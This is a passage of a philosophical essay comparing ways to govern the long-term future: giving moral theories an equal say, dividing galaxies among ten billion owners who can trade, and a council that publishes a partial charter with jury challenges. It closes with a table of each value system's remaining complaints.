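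Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss the objection that theories don't deserve an equal say, because we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If expansionists are right that far more is at stake on their view, rescaling hides this. Without some rescaling, though, a theory that hardly anyone believes could determine every decision if it implies enormous stakes. People with settled doctrines may object to giving disobedience to God any finite score, since they think no amount of benefit could outweigh it. Suffering-focused people, like the preservationists in the example, lose influence over ordinary decisions because they rate the outcomes they fear as so much worse than all the others.

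### Ten billion owners

The council could avoid these calculations by giving everything away, as in MacAskill's sketch, where ten billion people receive equal shares and then trade. He guessed that each person would get a thousand galaxies, based on the total of ten trillion he gave in the Future of Life Institute interview that MichaelA quotes. Each person would get two galaxies if the total were Ord's figure for those people could ever reach.

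In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explains why trade might satisfy people who disagree. Someone who wants to preserve Earth's biosphere can give up distant galaxies to a total utilitarian, who does not need Earth. Each might get 99.99 per cent of what they would have chosen. If 500 million of the ten billion owners care only about Earth, they could offer a billion galaxies for other people's claims on the planet, and many expansionists would accept.

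Trade helps much less when people all want the same galaxies. MacAskill imagines two utilitarians who disagree about what happiness is. If they split the universe and each fills half with the best lives by their own standards, each gets at least 50 per cent of the ideal. Filling the whole universe with some hybrid life would be better only if both considered that life more than half as good as their own ideal. MacAskill suspects there is usually no such life.

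Private owners may also neglect things that everyone values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 100, and any galaxy devoted to the common good at 1, whoever owns it. Acting alone, each will choose the simulations and get 100. If they all agreed to support the common good, each would get a million, but they would need some way to make the agreement binding.

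MacAskill's biggest worry about such arrangements is extortion. If suffering-focused people will pay a farmer to close a factory farm, someone else has a reason to open a worse one and demand payment to close it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people may carry out some of their threats, which could make the future worse than nothing. Majorities might also forbid the trades that a minority values most, as many countries now ban psychedelic drugs.

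Equal shares would not give people equal power either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that bargains inevitably reflect what each side could take by force, whatever we think of equality. An owner who could seize her neighbour's galaxy would get better terms than one who could not. Somebody would have to protect the weaker owners for as long as the division lasted, so the world would still need a steward, though with a narrower job.

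For some people, this division would be less partial than an interim council. Believers with a settled doctrine could live by their faith in their own galaxies without submitting it to an inquiry, and people with the present-people view could sell theirs at once to pay for medicine. But strict preservationists would have to persuade all the other owners to leave their property alone, and a single refusal would defeat them. Animals and people not yet born would own nothing, which matters greatly to anyone who fears that they will suffer. The division would also be permanent in practice once people had settled their galaxies, so one generation's view of ownership would bind all later ones. An interim council could correct an unfair rule later, provided it really is temporary.

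### Stewards who say which side they are on

The remaining possibility is to keep the council and give up the claim that it is neutral. The council would publish a charter stating what it believes, what it will do as a result, and whom it expects to lose. For example, it might commit itself to four rules:

1. Nobody may launch a self-replicating probe for 1,000 years, because a mistaken launch would be worse than the delay.
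2. Treatments for ageing are available to everyone immediately, because living people should not die for the sake of the inquiry.
3. Nobody may create beings for a life of torment.
4. Communities may live by their own doctrines but may not impose them on others by force.

Anyone could challenge these commitments by petition. If 1 per cent of the population signed, a jury chosen by lot would hear the case in public, and the council would have to answer it. The jury could suspend any rule except the launch ban, which would take a longer process to suspend because nobody can undo a launch.

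Patten's theory has a similar structure. He defends neutrality by appealing to the value of self-determination, which he does not claim is neutral. In his analogy, the United States stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its reason is partial, even though it helps neither side. The council could likewise fund expansionist and preservationist research equally while openly rejecting the idea that anyone may settle the question by force.

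Declaring a reason lets people check whether a prohibition meets Nozick's condition, that it must stay in force for the reasons that justify it. A council that had only called itself neutral could change its reasons without anyone noticing. With a declared reason, expansionists would also know which argument they had to defeat.

But a right to challenge the council may achieve little. The jurors will have grown up under the charter and may find its assumptions obvious. A preservationist who says that planets have claims of their own would be speaking to a jury made up only of people. If the council won all of 500 hearings, the record alone would not show whether the charter was excellent or the hearings were a sham. Challenges are most likely to succeed when the challenger and the jury share standards of argument, so people with settled doctrines would again be at a disadvantage.

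MacAskill cites the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 as a model for viatopia, because it fixed procedures that left later generations free to experiment and change course. The convention also shows how such terms can harm people who had no part in setting them. Its members barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then. The text was public and open to criticism, but enslaved people had no vote and no way to challenge it.

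An openly partial council would be as partial as a supposedly neutral one with the same rules, since the rules would help and harm the same people, but its partiality would be easier to see and correct. It might also lose support by being honest, because the groups named as losers could refuse to cooperate from the start, whereas a vague promise of neutrality might have persuaded them to join. That would be a serious problem if any of them could launch a probe. But groups that joined because of such a promise would still learn what the rules did to them, and might then be angrier about having been misled.

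The table gives the main complaint people with each value system could still make. The entries for openly partial stewardship assume that the four rules above apply.

| Proposal | Expansionist | Suffering-focused | Present-people | Preservationist | Settled-doctrine | Easily satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of treatment | Little, if the ban ends on time | Careless people get the same resources as careful ones | Little, if treatments are available | An allowance does not keep others away from the stars | May not rule over others | Little |
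| Larger later share | The council may break its promise | No control over other people's galaxies | Payment comes too late unless they can sell it now | No share makes up for one probe | A share cannot excuse disobedience to God | Little |
| Equal say through variance | Hides how much is at stake | Extreme fears reduce their say over ordinary decisions | Others can outvote them on treatments | Opponents can weaken their say by adding options | Absolute duties become finite scores | Others may still vote to put their planet at risk |
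| Ten billion equal shares | Some owners may refuse to sell or use their galaxies | Owners may cause suffering or threaten to | Little, if they can sell galaxies for medicine | Any one owner can launch a probe | Unbelievers own most of the universe | Their planet needs protection from its neighbours |
| Openly partial stewardship | Must wait 1,000 years | Settlement may begin before anyone can prevent the worst outcomes | Little | The ban is only temporary | The charter rejects any right to impose the truth | No permanent guarantee for their planet |
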